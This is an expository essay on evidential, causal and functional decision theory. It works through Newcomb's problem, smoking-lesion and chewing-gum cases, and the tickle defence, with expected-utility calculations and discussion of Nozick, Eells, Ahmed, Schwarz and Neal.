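# Whether the causes that produced an agent bear on how it should decide

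## How an act can be a sign of its own causes

Decision theory studies how an agent should choose when it cannot be sure what its choices will lead to. The usual rule is to maximise expected utility. For each available act, the agent multiplies the utility of every possible outcome (a number for how good it would be) by the outcome's probability and adds up the products. It then picks the act with the highest total. The rule does not specify which probabilities to use, and philosophers have disagreed about that since 1969. An act can make an outcome more probable by helping to cause it. It can also make an outcome more probable only in the sense that anyone who learned of the act would have more reason to expect the outcome, though the act did nothing to cause it.

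The simplest case is a coin of unknown bias, an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory*. Someone tosses the coin and it lands heads. That is some evidence that the next toss will land heads too, because it makes it more likely that the coin favours heads. But the first toss doesn't influence the second; both depend on how the coin was made.

Genes and upbringing, which people do not choose, shape what they do and may also shape other things they care about, such as whether they fall ill. A person's choice is then a bit like the first toss. She can learn something from it about how she was made, and so about her health, even though the choice does not affect her health. The dispute is over whether she should let that evidence guide her choice.

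### Newcomb's problem

The physicist William Newcomb invented the standard test case in 1960, and Nozick (1969) first published it in *Newcomb's Problem and Two Principles of Choice*. An agent faces a transparent box that holds $1,000 and an opaque box that holds either $1 million or nothing. She may take only the opaque box ("one-boxing") or take both ("two-boxing"). Earlier, a predictor examined her and guessed what she would do. It put the million in the opaque box if it expected her to one-box, and left that box empty if it expected her to two-box. The predictor has a good record. The agent knows all of this, wants only money, and cannot now change what the boxes hold.

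| | Predictor expected one-boxing | Predictor expected two-boxing |
|---|---|---|
| Agent takes the opaque box only | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Agent takes both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

In each column the bottom figure is $1,000 higher, so two-boxing seems better whatever the predictor did. Decision theorists call this a dominance argument. Such arguments are not always reliable. A student might reason that she will either pass her exam or fail it, that in both cases an evening off is more fun than studying, and that she should therefore not study. She wrongly treats passing as independent of studying.

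Wolfgang Schwarz's textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* traces the split between the two main theories to the kind of independence a dominance argument needs. Evidential theorists require states of the world that are *probabilistically* independent of the acts, while causal theorists require states that the acts do not *influence*. The choice of boxes doesn't influence the contents of the opaque box, but the two are probabilistically dependent, so evidential theorists can accuse the two-boxer of making the student's mistake. The two-boxer replies that the student was wrong to ignore an influence, whereas the choice of boxes has no influence on the contents.

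The two theories can be written side by side. Let K stand for a state that the agent's act cannot influence, such as "the opaque box is full", and let u(A, K) be the utility of doing act A in that state. Each formula adds up a term for every possible K:

Evidential: V(A) = Σ P(K | A) × u(A, K)

Causal: U(A) = Σ P(K) × u(A, K)

Here P(K | A) is the conditional probability of K given A, which is the probability of both together divided by the probability of A. Evidential decision theory (EDT) is the view that one should choose the act with the best expected outcome, calculated using these conditional probabilities. Causal decision theory (CDT) is the view that one should choose the act whose effects are best in expectation, holding fixed whatever the act cannot influence. *Causation, decision theory, and Bell's theorem* (Cavalcanti 2009) shows, with a slightly more general pair of formulas,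 that the two theories disagree over whether to use the probability of K given A. A follower of CDT disregards any correlation between her act and the states she cannot affect.

Now put in the money. Suppose the predictor is right with probability R, whichever choice the agent makes. Under EDT, one-boxing is worth R × 1,000,000. Two-boxing is worth (1 − R) × 1,001,000 + R × 1,000, which simplifies to (1 − R) × 1,000,000 + 1,000. One-boxing comes out ahead when

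R × 1,000,000 > (1 − R) × 1,000,000 + 1,000,

which rearranges to 2,000,000 × R > 1,001,000, or R > 0.5005. At R = 0.9, a figure that several writers use, one-boxing is worth $900,000 and two-boxing $101,000.

Under CDT, the predictor's accuracy doesn't affect which choice is better. If p is the agent's probability that the box is full, one-boxing is worth p × 1,000,000 and two-boxing is worth 1,000 more, whatever the value of p. The theories therefore give different answers as soon as the predictor does very slightly better than a coin toss.

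Neal (2026), in *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, emphasizes how low this threshold is, because it means that a Newcomb problem does not need a near-infallible predictor. Nozick presumed that everybody would take both boxes at an accuracy of 0.6, and that opinions would divide only when the predictor was almost certain to be right. Neal doubts that this is true of people, and it is false of EDT, which at 0.6 gives an expected payoff of $600,000 for taking one box and $401,000 for taking both. The threshold depends on the prizes, and rises to 0.55 if the large one is only ten times the small one.

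The probability R in the EDT formula has to be the agent's own, given everything she knows about herself, and a predictor's record with other people may not apply to her. Even if the predictor is right about nine people in ten, she might have reason to think she is among those it gets wrong. Neal therefore stipulates that nothing the agent knows, including how her deliberation is going, should change her estimate of the predictor's accuracy given her choice. Many disputes about real or realistic cases are about whether this condition holds.

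The best-known argument for one-boxing is that one-boxers end up rich. Schwarz's textbook gives the causal theorist's reply with an analogy: people who fly business class are richer on average than people who fly economy, but flying business class doesn't make them rich. On this view, the one-boxers who got a million were lucky to face a full box, and they left $1,000 behind. The textbook also describes a friend who has seen inside the opaque box and wants the agent to do well. The friend will advise taking both boxes whether the opaque box is full or empty. The agent can work this out without being told, and it seems odd to go against the advice. One-boxers are not persuaded, because people who follow the friend's advice mostly go home with only $1,000.

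### A gene behind an act and an illness

Newcomb's problem does not specify how the predictor makes its prediction, so it is unclear what the agent's choice is a sign of. Medical versions are more explicit. In Cavalcanti's version, a man named Fred lives in a world where smoking does not cause lung cancer, and a gene accounts for the link between them. Twenty percent of smokers carry the gene, compared with 2% of non-smokers. Carriers nearly always get cancer, and other people almost never do. (Philosophers more often use a lesion instead of a gene, and call this the smoking lesion problem.) Fred likes smoking a little and dreads cancer a lot. His utilities are 1 for smoking without cancer, 0 for neither, −99 for smoking with cancer, and −100 for cancer without smoking.

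The gene is a common cause, an earlier factor that influences both the act and the outcome. The two are therefore correlated, though neither causes the other. Under EDT, smoking is worth 0.2 × (−99) + 0.8 × 1 = −19, and abstaining is worth 0.02 × (−100) = −2. Fred should therefore abstain under EDT, even though abstaining does not protect his lungs.

Suppose a town has 1,000 smokers, 200 of whom carry the gene, and 1,000 non-smokers, 20 of whom carry it. For simplicity, suppose also that carriers always get cancer and non-carriers never do. Someone who doesn't know whether a townsman carries the gene should put his risk of cancer at 20% if he smokes and 2% if he doesn't. Someone who does know should put it at 100% for a carrier and 0% for a non-carrier, whether or not he smokes. The gene *screens off* smoking from cancer, which means that P(cancer | gene and smoking) = P(cancer | gene). If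 Fred took a genetic test, he would therefore no longer have an evidential reason to abstain, whatever the result.

An intervention also removes the correlation, without anyone having to learn anything about genes. Intervening on something means setting it from outside, so that its usual causes no longer influence it. MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli (2023), in *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs*, point to the randomised trial as the practical model. Suppose that an experimenter draws lots to decide which 1,000 of the townspeople will smoke, and that everyone complies. The gene no longer affects who smokes, so there are about 110 carriers among the smokers and about 110 among the non-smokers, and the cancer rate is about 11% in both groups.

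A follower of CDT evaluates her own acts as if they were interventions of this kind. If Fred puts his chance of carrying the gene at 11%, smoking is worth 0.11 × (−99) + 0.89 × 1 = −10 and abstaining is worth −11. Smoking would still be worth one point more than abstaining at any other starting probability.

Fred can think of his choice as another entry in the survey of smokers and non-smokers or as the drawing of a lot, but there are objections to both. If he treats it as a survey entry, he gives up a pleasure to avoid bad news about a fact he cannot change. The lot is an imperfect model because, as MacDermott and colleagues note, whoever assigns the acts in such a trial has to stand outside the system, so that a predictor, for instance, could not have foreseen the assignment. Fred is inside the system, since he makes the choice by deliberating, and his genes may have influenced his deliberation.

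Newcomb's problem has the same causal structure once we ask how the predictor makes its prediction. MacDermott and colleagues model the agent's "predisposition" as a common cause, which is in place before the predictor looks and influences both the prediction and her act. An evidential reasoner infers her predisposition from her act, and then infers what is in the box from her predisposition. A causal reasoner removes the link between predisposition and act before she calculates. If both boxes are transparent, the evidential reasoner takes both, as the causal reasoner does, because she can already see the contents and her choice gives her no further evidence about them.

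### Functional decision theory

A more recent theory, functional decision theory (FDT), has the agent intervene further back than her act. Yudkowsky and Soares (2017), in *Functional Decision Theory*, argue that an agent should treat her decision as the output of a mathematical function and ask which output would have the best results. On this view, she should choose as if fixing the output of her decision procedure wherever that procedure is run or modelled.

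Yudkowsky and Soares give the example of two calculators on opposite sides of the globe, both working out 6288 + 1048. Neither affects the other, but if one shows 7336, the other will too, unless something has broken. They call this link *subjunctive dependence*, meaning that two things depend on the output of the same procedure. It does not require a shared history, since two species that never met could build calculators that agree. Correlation is not enough to establish it. If both calculators happen to be pink, painting one green would not change the other's colour, and no common calculation connects the two colours.

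When a follower of FDT compares her options, she varies the output of her decision procedure and everything that depends on it, including her act and the guess of a predictor who has modelled her reasoning. She holds everything else fixed. If the predictor is right 99% of the time, one-boxing has an expected value of $990,000 and two-boxing $11,000, so she takes one box. In Fred's position she smokes, because on Yudkowsky and Soares's account a disease involves no prediction of anyone's decision, so the risk is the same whether or not she smokes.

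The theory's proponents concede that they have no general method for working out what else would be different if the function had a different output. The function has only one output for a given input, so a different one is mathematically impossible. The agent therefore has to supply her own account of what depends on what. This is easy when a predictor runs a faithful copy of her reasoning. It is much less clear what the account should be for a gene that influences how she reasons but does no reasoning itself.

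### Four routes from a cause to an act

The story about Fred left out how the gene gets people to smoke. To fill that in, one has to separate two things that are easy to run together. A *decision procedure* is the whole process in an agent that turns its beliefs and desires into an act. It includes noticing the options, guessing at probabilities, doing the sums and knowing when to stop. A *decision rule* is the principle within that process that ranks the options, such as CDT or EDT. Two people may both accept CDT and still have different procedures, because one of them is careless with the arithmetic. (The vocabulary is not uniform. MacDermott and colleagues use "decision rule" for the agent's policy, meaning what it would do given each thing it might observe.)

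A prior cause can reach an act by four routes, and the gene could take any of them:

- It could work through beliefs. Carriers might be prone to think that tobacco steadies the nerves, and smoke for that reason.
- It could work through desires, by giving carriers a craving. This is how people usually imagine the case.
- It could work through the decision rule. Carriers and non-carriers might believe the same things and want the same things, but carriers grow up inclined to reason as CDT requires and the others as EDT requires. The carriers conclude that they should smoke.
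- It could bypass deliberation. Fred thinks the matter over, reaches whatever conclusion he reaches, and his hand goes to the packet regardless.

Causes have fewer ways to influence the choice in Newcomb's problem, because the problem gives every participant the same desire, for money, and the same beliefs about the set-up. Neal infers that if participants still choose differently, they must differ in their decision rules or in how well they apply them. Being bad at arithmetic, for example, changes the procedure a participant follows but not the rule.

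Fred cannot tell from his statistics which route the gene takes. Carriers could make up 20% of smokers and 2% of non-smokers on any of the four routes, and the two expected-utility formulas would use the same numbers. But the routes can differ in how much of the cause he can notice in himself before he acts. He may feel a craving, for example, or be able to list his beliefs. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher Paul Horwich has objected that even an agent who knows her beliefs and desires may be unaware of the mechanism by which they produce her choice.

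## A gene that works through desire

Fred's predicament goes back to Nozick's 1969 paper. In one of its examples, a man must choose between graduate school and a career as a professional athlete, and he somewhat prefers graduate school. He may have inherited a fatal disease that strikes in middle age. If so, he also inherited a leaning towards academic work. Choosing graduate school would therefore be evidence that he had the disease, but it would not harm his health. Nozick thought it clear that the man should follow his preference, and he challenged one-boxers to explain why Newcomb's problem should be any different.

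In an endnote, Nozick conceded that the example does not quite work. Preferring the academic life should be as strong a sign of the inherited tendency as choosing it, and the man already knows what he prefers. He has no reason to feel safer if he goes into sport but still wishes he were a scholar.

Nozick also listed what a better example would need. The tendency should be detectable only from a person's parents' genes or from what he decides, not from his preferences. It should also probably be absent in anyone who decides against the academic life, even if he does so only to avoid the bad news. Nozick did not see how to work out these details coherently, and philosophers have argued about them ever since, mostly using examples about smoking instead of careers.

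### The smoking lesion

The next well-known version was about a king. In Allan Gibbard and William Harper's paper of 1978, Solomon wants to send for another man's wife. He knows that kings without charisma often do this and are often overthrown, but what provokes the revolts is their sneaky and ignoble bearing, not the wives. Brian Skyrms supplied the smoking version in 1980. As Yudkowsky and Soares tell it, an arterial lesion makes people love smoking and gives 99% of them a fatal lung cancer, which only 1% of other people get. Smoking is worth $1,000 to the agent and escaping the cancer is worth $1 million. (The dollars stand for utility.)

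These are the same prizes as in Newcomb's problem, and the evidential and causal calculations are the same too. But people still disagree about Newcomb's problem, while Neal knows of nobody who denies that the agent here should smoke. He shows the difference by adapting the one-boxer's taunt, "If you're so smart, why ain'cha rich?" A non-smoker could ask a dying smoker why, if he is so smart, he is dying. The smoker can answer that he has the lesion through no fault of his own, and that the non-smoker gave up a pleasure for nothing.

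Neal suggests that smoking may have become the favourite example because people thought that someone had once believed the story. Ronald Fisher, a geneticist and one of the founders of modern statistics, did believe it. In 1957 and 1958 he argued that the studies linking cigarettes to lung cancer had established only a correlation, and suggested that certain genes might incline people both to smoke and to develop the disease. He noted that identical twins resembled each other in their smoking habits more than fraternal twins did, so genes seemed to have some influence on who smoked.

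In 1959 the statistician Jerome Cornfield and several colleagues worked out how common such a gene would have to be among smokers. Cigarette smokers were getting lung cancer at about nine times the rate of non-smokers. If smoking itself did nothing, a gene could produce that ratio only if it was at least nine times as common among smokers as among non-smokers, and nobody had evidence of any such gene. (Fred's gene, at 20% against 2%, meets this condition, but Cavalcanti invented it.) Fisher's hypothesis also didn't explain well why people who stopped smoking lowered their risk, or why lung cancer had become so much more common within a few decades. In 1964 the US Surgeon General's report concluded that smoking causes lung cancer in men. Geneticists have since found variants associated with both heavier smoking and lung cancer, but their effects are far too small to explain the ninefold difference.

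### The chewing-gum case

Readers who know that smoking causes cancer may find it hard to reason as if it did not. Yudkowsky (2010), in *Timeless Decision Theory*, therefore uses chewing gum instead. In his story, a study finds that 90% of people who chew gum die of throat abscesses before the age of 50, compared with 10% of people who do not. A second study then finds that most chewers carry a gene called CGTA, and it breaks down the death rates:

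| | Chews gum | Does not chew gum |
|---|---|---|
| Has the gene | 89% die | 99% die |
| Lacks the gene | 8% die | 11% die |

Gum helps in both rows, and a laboratory test shows that chewing it kills the bacteria responsible. Chewers die more often overall because so many of them have the gene. Yudkowsky's explanation for this link is that natural selection has given carriers a taste for gum because they are so vulnerable and gum protects them.

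His figures are slightly inconsistent. The death rate among all chewers has to lie between 8% and 89%, so it cannot be 90%, and the rate among all non-chewers cannot be below 11%. This does not affect the argument, but a calculation needs consistent figures, so suppose that half the population chews, and that 86% of chewers and 14% of non-chewers have the gene.

Under EDT, the agent works out her chance of dying given each act:

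Chewing: 0.86 × 0.89 + 0.14 × 0.08 = 0.78

Not chewing: 0.14 × 0.99 + 0.86 × 0.11 = 0.23

She should therefore not chew the gum. This result would hold even if the connection between chewing gum and carrying the gene were much weaker. If 14% of non-chewers are carriers, EDT recommends against chewing when more than about 19% of chewers are carriers.

Under CDT she uses the same probability of having the gene for both acts. Half of the whole population are carriers, so she gets:

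Chewing: 0.5 × 0.89 + 0.5 × 0.08 = 0.485

Not chewing: 0.5 × 0.99 + 0.5 × 0.11 = 0.55

She should chew gum whatever the probability that she carries the gene, because gum lowers the risk by ten percentage points for a carrier and by three for anyone else. The case is a stronger objection to EDT than the smoking lesion, because giving up gum in Yudkowsky's story means losing some protection against a fatal disease, while giving up cigarettes in Skyrms's means losing a pleasure.

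### The tickle defence

The philosopher Ellery Eells replied on behalf of EDT in the early 1980s. He argued that the calculation above leaves out something the agent knows. Applied to the gum, his argument runs as follows:

1. The gene can lead a rational person to chew only by changing what she believes or wants. Here it gives her a craving.
2. She knows what she believes and wants, so she can tell whether she has the craving. (This is the "tickle".)
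3. Given her beliefs and desires, the gene makes no further difference to which act she will judge to be rational. Her act therefore adds no evidence about the gene.
4. EDT requires her to use probabilities that reflect everything she knows. Her probability of having the gene is then the same whether she chews or not.
5. All that is left to compare is what gum does to her throat, so she should chew.

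In an imaginary town of 2,000 people, half crave gum. The gene is present in 95% of those who crave gum and 5% of those who don't. One person in ten abstains despite the craving or chews gum without it, for reasons unrelated to the gene.

| | Have the gene | Lack the gene |
|---|---|---|
| Crave gum and chew | 855 | 45 |
| Crave gum and do not chew | 95 | 5 |
| Do not crave gum but chew | 5 | 95 |
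| Do not crave gum and do not chew | 45 | 855 |

Of the 1,000 chewers, 860 have the gene, and so do 140 of the 1,000 non-chewers, which matches the percentages above. For someone who knows only whether a neighbour chews, chewing is a very bad sign. But the agent also knows whether she craves gum. If she does, her probability of having the gene is 95% whether she chews or not (855 of the 900 cravers who chew have it, as do 95 of the 100 who don't). Her chance of dying is 85% if she chews and about 95% if she doesn't. If she has no craving, it is 12% if she chews and 15% if she doesn't. Chewing is now the right choice under both EDT and CDT.

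She still has the bad news, because it came with the craving, before she had decided anything, and refusing the gum would not change it. Nozick's endnote implies the same about the man who would rather be a scholar. Eells developed Nozick's worry about one example into a general defence of EDT.

### Where the gene acts

Eells's argument fails if the gene affects what she does in some other way. Suppose that it also affects whether people act on their cravings. Of the 950 carriers who crave gum, 855 still chew, but only 25 of the 50 non-carriers who crave it now do, a change that moves just 20 people in the table. Even for an agent who knows that she craves gum, her act is then evidence about whether she carries the gene, because carriers make up 97% of the people with cravings who chew and 79% of those who don't. Her chance of dying is 87% if she chews and 81% if she doesn't, so EDT again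 recommends not chewing.

Bas van Fraassen proposed a smoking case of this kind, in which the gene influences whether an intention to smoke leads to smoking. Schwarz (2021), in *Realistic Newcomb Problems (EDC, ch.4)*, discusses a reply by Arif Ahmed, who defends EDT in *Evidence, Decision and Causality* (2014). Ahmed argues that if something can come between the intention and the act, the agent is really choosing whether to *try* to smoke, not whether to smoke. Trying isn't a sign of the gene, even if succeeding is, so under EDT she should try.

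Schwarz accepts this reply, which works if the gene interferes after the agent has made up her mind. It would not work if the gene interfered earlier, for instance by changing the decision rule that turns her desires into an intention. Eells thought this could not happen to a rational person, but Neal disagrees.

### Whether she knows what she wants

Schwarz finds the premise about self-knowledge harder to accept. According to Schwarz, Ahmed borrows Paul Horwich's idea that an agent who did not know her own beliefs and desires could not apply a decision rule. Schwarz calls this confused. Decision theory requires her to choose the act that is best by her actual beliefs and desires, and she might do so reliably even if she cannot say what they are. Many popular psychological theories hold that much of what people do is driven by desires they don't know they have.

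Eells's answer for agents with poor introspection is what Yudkowsky calls the meta-tickle defence. Such an agent can still notice which way she is leaning. She makes a tentative decision, treats it as evidence about herself, reconsiders, and repeats this until her decision stops changing. Yudkowsky objects that she may have to revise the probabilities of her own decisions sharply as she does this, and that nothing guarantees the process will end.

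Ahmed similarly suggests that an agent who is unaware of her desire would discover it by deliberating. Schwarz objects that her growing confidence about what she will do comes too late to help. If she is certain that she will smoke, smoking would give her no further news, but she has already decided. The value of abstaining is then also undefined in EDT, because it depends on probabilities conditional on something she considers impossible. If she is only fairly confident, smoking would still give her bad news.

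This objection works against the idea that confidence about the act is enough by itself. It is weaker if the leaning comes from the craving and she can recognise that it does, because she then has her tickle while both options are open. How much weaker depends on what she learns from the leaning. If she learns only that she likes gum, and carriers like it more intensely than other people, chewing may still be evidence of how strong her liking is. Chewing gives her no further evidence only if she already knows her desires as precisely as the gene affects them.

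Ahmed also has an argument that assumes less self-knowledge. Suppose the agent knows that smoking would be worse news than abstaining, and that if she abstains it will be for that reason. Then abstaining shows only that she is the kind of person who avoids acts that bring bad news, which is evidence about how she reasons and not about whether she has the gene. So smoking is not worse news after all, which contradicts the assumption. Schwarz is not sure he follows every step, and he describes a case in which the agent does not know whether smoking is bad news, so the argument does not apply. Where its assumptions hold, though, it shows the difficulty in the second half of Nozick's endnote. The disease has to be less likely in people who turn down the academic life *in order to* avoid the bad news, and a gene that affects only what people like gives no reason to expect that.

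### The wrong explanation of the right answer

Neal finds the tickle defence "perhaps too clever" and doubts that it explains why nearly everybody says that the agent should smoke. He suspects that people are intuitively reasoning causally, and that defenders of EDT have afterwards tried to take causation out of that reasoning.

This is plausible as a guess about psychology. People who hear the story generally answer without asking whether the agent has checked herself for cravings. They notice that smoking is harmless in the story. But Eells only has to answer the charge that EDT gives a foolish recommendation, not explain people's intuition. If his premises are true, EDT's recommendation isn't foolish.

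Neal, drawing on a remark of Ahmed's, identifies a drawback of this defence. If the agent can sense the tickle, EDT and CDT recommend the same choice, so she is not in a real smoking lesion problem, meaning one that could help to decide between the two theories. The universal verdict that she should smoke then counts neither for nor against EDT. For the case to be a test, it has to be stipulated that she cannot detect the desire, and it is much less obvious that people who share the usual intuition were imagining an agent like that.

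*Evidential Decision Theory and the Ostrich* (Isaacs and Levinstein 2024) therefore presents a case where introspection doesn't help. Captors toss a coin to decide whether to torture a prisoner. In each of two rounds they show him a light, which is nine times as likely to be red if the coin has gone against him. Whenever he sees red, he may pay $1 to ensure that any later light is red too. They erase his memory after the first round, and he is certain that he decides the same way every time. Paying cannot change how the coin landed. But if he is someone who pays, the red light in front of him may be there only because he paid earlier, so it is weaker evidence that he will be tortured. In a version where the lights also differ in brightness, his probability of torture is 0.9 if he doesn't pay and about 0.87 if he does. Under EDT he should pay if he minds torture enough. Introspection doesn't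 change this because, even if he knows all his desires, he has to choose before he knows what he chose last time.

Eells held that the tickle defence also applies to Newcomb's problem. The agent's beliefs and desires underlie both her act and the prediction, so once she is aware of them, she should take both boxes under EDT. According to Yudkowsky, most decision theorists at the time already favoured two-boxing and counted this in the defence's favour. He would rather have a theory on which one chews the gum and takes only one box. He considers applying the defence only to the gum case, but doubts that decision theorists would accept this without a reason for treating the cases differently.

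### The lesion in functional decision theory

Yudkowsky argues from what an agent would agree to in advance. If a follower of CDT could bind herself to take one box before the predictor examines her, she would, because her commitment would cause the predictor to fill the box. She would refuse to bind herself never to smoke, because that commitment would not improve her chances of survival. Yudkowsky concludes that the two problems differ in structure, even though their payoffs match.

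FDT accounts for this difference in the decision itself, so a follower of FDT would smoke in Fred's position. To turn this into a calculation, Yudkowsky and Soares stipulate that the lesion gets people to smoke by changing what they like. An agent with the lesion values smoking at $1,000, while one without it values smoking at −$1. Their agent, Fiona, follows FDT but cannot tell which values she has.

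She might therefore be running either of two procedures, one for people who like smoking and one for people who don't, and the lesion determines which of them controls her act. Take the case where she likes it. She asks what would happen if the procedure for people who like smoking had the output "smoke", and what would happen if it had the output "refrain". Neither output alters the probability p that she has the lesion. If she has it, she has a 1% chance of escaping cancer, worth $10,000. If she lacks it, she has a 99% chance, worth $990,000, and the other procedure will lead her to refrain in any case. The two totals are:

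Smoke: p × (10,000 + 1,000) + (1 − p) × 990,000

Refrain: p × 10,000 + (1 − p) × 990,000

Smoking comes out ahead by p × $1,000, so she smokes. If one person in ten has the lesion, the advantage is $100.

In this set-up, Fiona smokes only if she has the lesion. Her smoking is therefore conclusive evidence of the lesion to anyone watching, which makes the correlation stronger than in most versions of the story. She disregards the correlation because the lesion does not depend on her procedure's output. This is easy to judge when the lesion changes only her tastes, which are an input to the procedure, and does not affect how she reasons.

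The stipulation that she cannot see her own values is odder. In an online post on FDT's predecessor, *Timeless Decision Theory and Meta-Circular Decision Theory*, Yudkowsky had treated an agent's desires as part of the known starting conditions of her reasoning. She would already have learned about the gene from her desire to smoke, as Eells said. His formulation of the theory did not cover agents who, like Fiona, cannot observe their own desires.

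Yudkowsky and Soares admit that the result is contrived. They grant Eells's objection that it seems unrealistic for people to choose while uncertain of their own desires. They also object on EDT's behalf that if everyone in the population followed EDT and believed the statistics, nobody would smoke, and smoking could not be correlated with the lesion. For the statistics to stay true, the evidential reasoner would have to live among people who decide by some other procedure, without knowing that they do. Yudkowsky and Soares call the problem "badly confused", include it only for its historical significance, and recommend that philosophers abandon it.

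## A gene that works through the decision rule

A lesion that changed an agent's decision rule but not her beliefs or desires would give her no craving to notice, so Eells's tickle defence would not apply as it stands. Nozick had already imagined such a gene in his 1969 paper. In his example, two brothers face a prisoner's dilemma. Each has a "dominant" act, which is better for him whatever the other does, but both are worse off if both choose it than if neither does. Some people have a gene that makes them choose the dominant act. A brother who chooses it has reason to think that he has the gene, that his brother has it too, and that his brother will make the same choice.

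Nozick observed in an endnote that the evidence weakens along this chain. Suppose half of people have the gene, 95% of them choose the dominant act, and 5% of other people do. A brother who chooses it can then be 95% sure he has the gene. Even if his brother's genes match his own, he can be only 90.5% sure (0.95 × 0.95 + 0.05 × 0.05) that his brother will choose it too.

This gene influences which principle people follow rather than what they like. Neal remarks that Nozick seems to have found this case as plausible as his other examples. Eells and Ahmed, two leading defenders of EDT, both considered a common cause that works this way and rejected it, for different reasons.

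### Two reasons to think it impossible

Ahmed's argument, which Neal quotes from the 2014 book, starts with people who have never heard of a link between smoking and cancer. If the lesion is at all realistic, it makes them smoke more too. But under both CDT and EDT, these people should smoke, because they enjoy it and, as far as they know, it isn't a sign of anything bad. They would smoke whichever rule the lesion gave them, so it must promote smoking in some other way. Ahmed calls it "absurd" to suppose that the lesion works by promoting a decision rule.

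In an imaginary town of 2,000 people, everyone has Fred's utilities of one point for smoking and minus 100 for cancer. Half of them have the lesion, which always leads to cancer, and the others never get cancer. The lesion's only other effect is on how people reason.

| | Have the lesion | Lack the lesion |
|---|---|---|
| Reason as CDT requires | 900 | 100 |
| Reason as EDT requires | 100 | 900 |

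As long as nobody suspects a link, all 2,000 people smoke. A survey would find no correlation between smoking and cancer, because there would be no non-smokers to compare with the smokers.

The argument does not rule out a lesion that works in two ways at once. The lesion might give carriers a craving, which makes them smoke more whether or not they know the statistics, and also incline them to reason causally, which affects their smoking only once they know the statistics. Ahmed's premise that the lesion promotes smoking *equally* in informed and uninformed people is an assumption about how lesions work, and someone inventing an example need not adopt it.

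Eells argued from the meaning of rationality. He said in his 1982 book, in a passage Neal also quotes, that a rational agent's probabilities and desires fix which act she will judge correct, whether or not she has the lesion. A common cause can change what a rational person believes or wants, but not which rule she uses, because reason alone settles the rule. An agent who knows some decision theory will believe this about other rational people too. She will therefore think that the lesion can cause them to smoke only through their beliefs and desires, and the tickle defence will apply.

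Eells's 1982 defence also assumed that the common cause forms a "conjunctive fork" with its two effects, meaning roughly that the cause screens off each effect from the other. In *Common Causes and Decision Theory*, a 1986 paper that its publisher put online in 2022, Eells and Sober (2022) dropped this assumption and concluded that the defence relies on claims about rational deliberation, not causality. If so, a lesion that interferes with deliberation challenges the claims the defence most depends on.

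### A correlation that starts with a false belief

Neal accepts that Ahmed's reasoning works for a population in which some people don't know the statistics, or don't know that the correlation is non-causal. He replies with a history in which everybody knows the same things:

1. At some time in the past, everyone believed that smoking and cancer were correlated and that smoking did not cause the cancer. They were wrong about the correlation, which did not yet exist. They all wanted to smoke, but wanted much more to avoid cancer.
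2. Because of this belief, some people gave up smoking and others carried on.
3. Researchers later found a real correlation. They also ran a trial in which they assigned people at random to smoke or not, and the two groups got cancer equally often. So smoking was not the cause.
4. Interviewers found that smokers and non-smokers had the same beliefs about smoking and the same desire to smoke.
5. Everyone now knows all this.

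Neal concludes that something, such as a lesion, must affect both the risk of cancer and the rule people use to decide. Those who have it tend to use a rule like CDT, under which they should smoke.

The false belief at the start answers Ahmed. A lesion that affects only decision rules cannot produce a difference in smoking until people think that smoking is bad news. In the town, a rumour would be enough. With these utilities, EDT recommends abstaining once the rumoured risk of cancer is more than one percentage point higher for smokers than for non-smokers. The 1,000 evidential reasoners then stop, and the 1,000 causal reasoners continue. Of those who still smoke, 90% have the lesion, compared with 10% of those who have stopped, so the rumour is now true.

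Neal admits that the story is implausible, but thinks it is not much more implausible than the usual story about a lesion and a craving. It requires a physical condition to change how people think, which strokes and brain injuries sometimes do. Schwarz sets an even lower standard in *Realistic Newcomb Problems (EDC, ch.4)*, arguing that a case counts against EDT if we can coherently imagine it and EDT's advice in it is clearly bad, even if the case could not easily arise.

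Neal replies to Eells that a generally rational temperament is not enough, because everyone involved must have correctly worked out which decision theory applies to problems of this kind. The long dispute over Newcomb's problem is evidence that people keep making mistakes about this for decades, despite careful thought. According to the wiki article *Newcomb's problem*, 39.0% of the professional philosophers in a 2020 survey chose to take both boxes and 31.2% chose to take one, so at least 31.2% were wrong, whichever answer is correct.

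This seems right as a reply to Eells. His premise is about people who *are* rational, and the agent can know only that she is trying to be. A carrier who smokes and a non-carrier who abstains may each be convinced that the other has reasoned badly. Even if the agent takes her own rationality for granted, as Eells could say she should, she still has to work out what rationality requires, and in Neal's story her answer is evidence of whether she carries the gene.

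Ahmed's position is also awkward because, as Neal points out, Ahmed himself allows in discussing the prisoner's dilemma that a common cause can affect how people deliberate, and that this can undermine the tickle defence.

### Whether she should still smoke

For a townswoman who doesn't know which rule she uses, EDT now favors abstaining and CDT favors smoking. Under EDT, smoking is worth 0.9 × (−99) + 0.1 × 1 = −89 and abstaining is worth 0.1 × (−100) = −10. Under CDT, she has a 50% chance of having the lesion whatever she does, so smoking is worth −49 and abstaining −50.

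Neal concludes that she should smoke. He compares her situation to a more ordinary one. Suppose you notice that the people you consider rational get cancer more often than the people you consider irrational. This would be surprising but not mysterious, since one gene might influence both thinking and cancer. Neal doubts that the idea of protecting yourself by doing something you regard as irrational is even coherent.

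The comparison supports acting on one's own view of what is rational, but not one view over the other. It concerns whether someone who already thinks that smoking is the rational choice should act against her own judgement. A convinced follower of EDT in the town thinks that abstaining is the rational choice. In her view, the rational people stay healthy, and she can abstain as they do without going against her judgement.

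Neal also checks whether the usual exchanges between smokers and non-smokers still make sense. A dying smoker can still say that she has the lesion through no fault of her own. She would find it harder to tell a healthy non-smoker that he could have done better, because in her view he lacks the clear head that comes with the lesion and would have needed an unusual effort of reasoning.

He supposes that defenders of EDT would smoke when the lesion works through desire, and his main challenge to them is to justify abstaining when it works through the rule. They can answer with the tickle defence. Someone who has noticed her craving learns nothing more about the lesion by smoking, but someone who hasn't noticed her rule does learn something, so EDT treats the two cases differently. Only people who smoke in the first case for causal reasons, rather than evidential ones, will feel pressure to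 smoke in the second.

The agreement about the original lesion is also not quite as complete as Neal thinks. In an online discussion, *The Smoking Lesion*, one participant maintained that anyone who wants to win should take one box and should not smoke. Another replied that the cases differ because the predictor in Newcomb's problem detects a disposition to take both boxes and responds to it, so having the disposition costs the agent money. A disposition to smoke is harmless in itself and merely tends to occur in people who get cancer.

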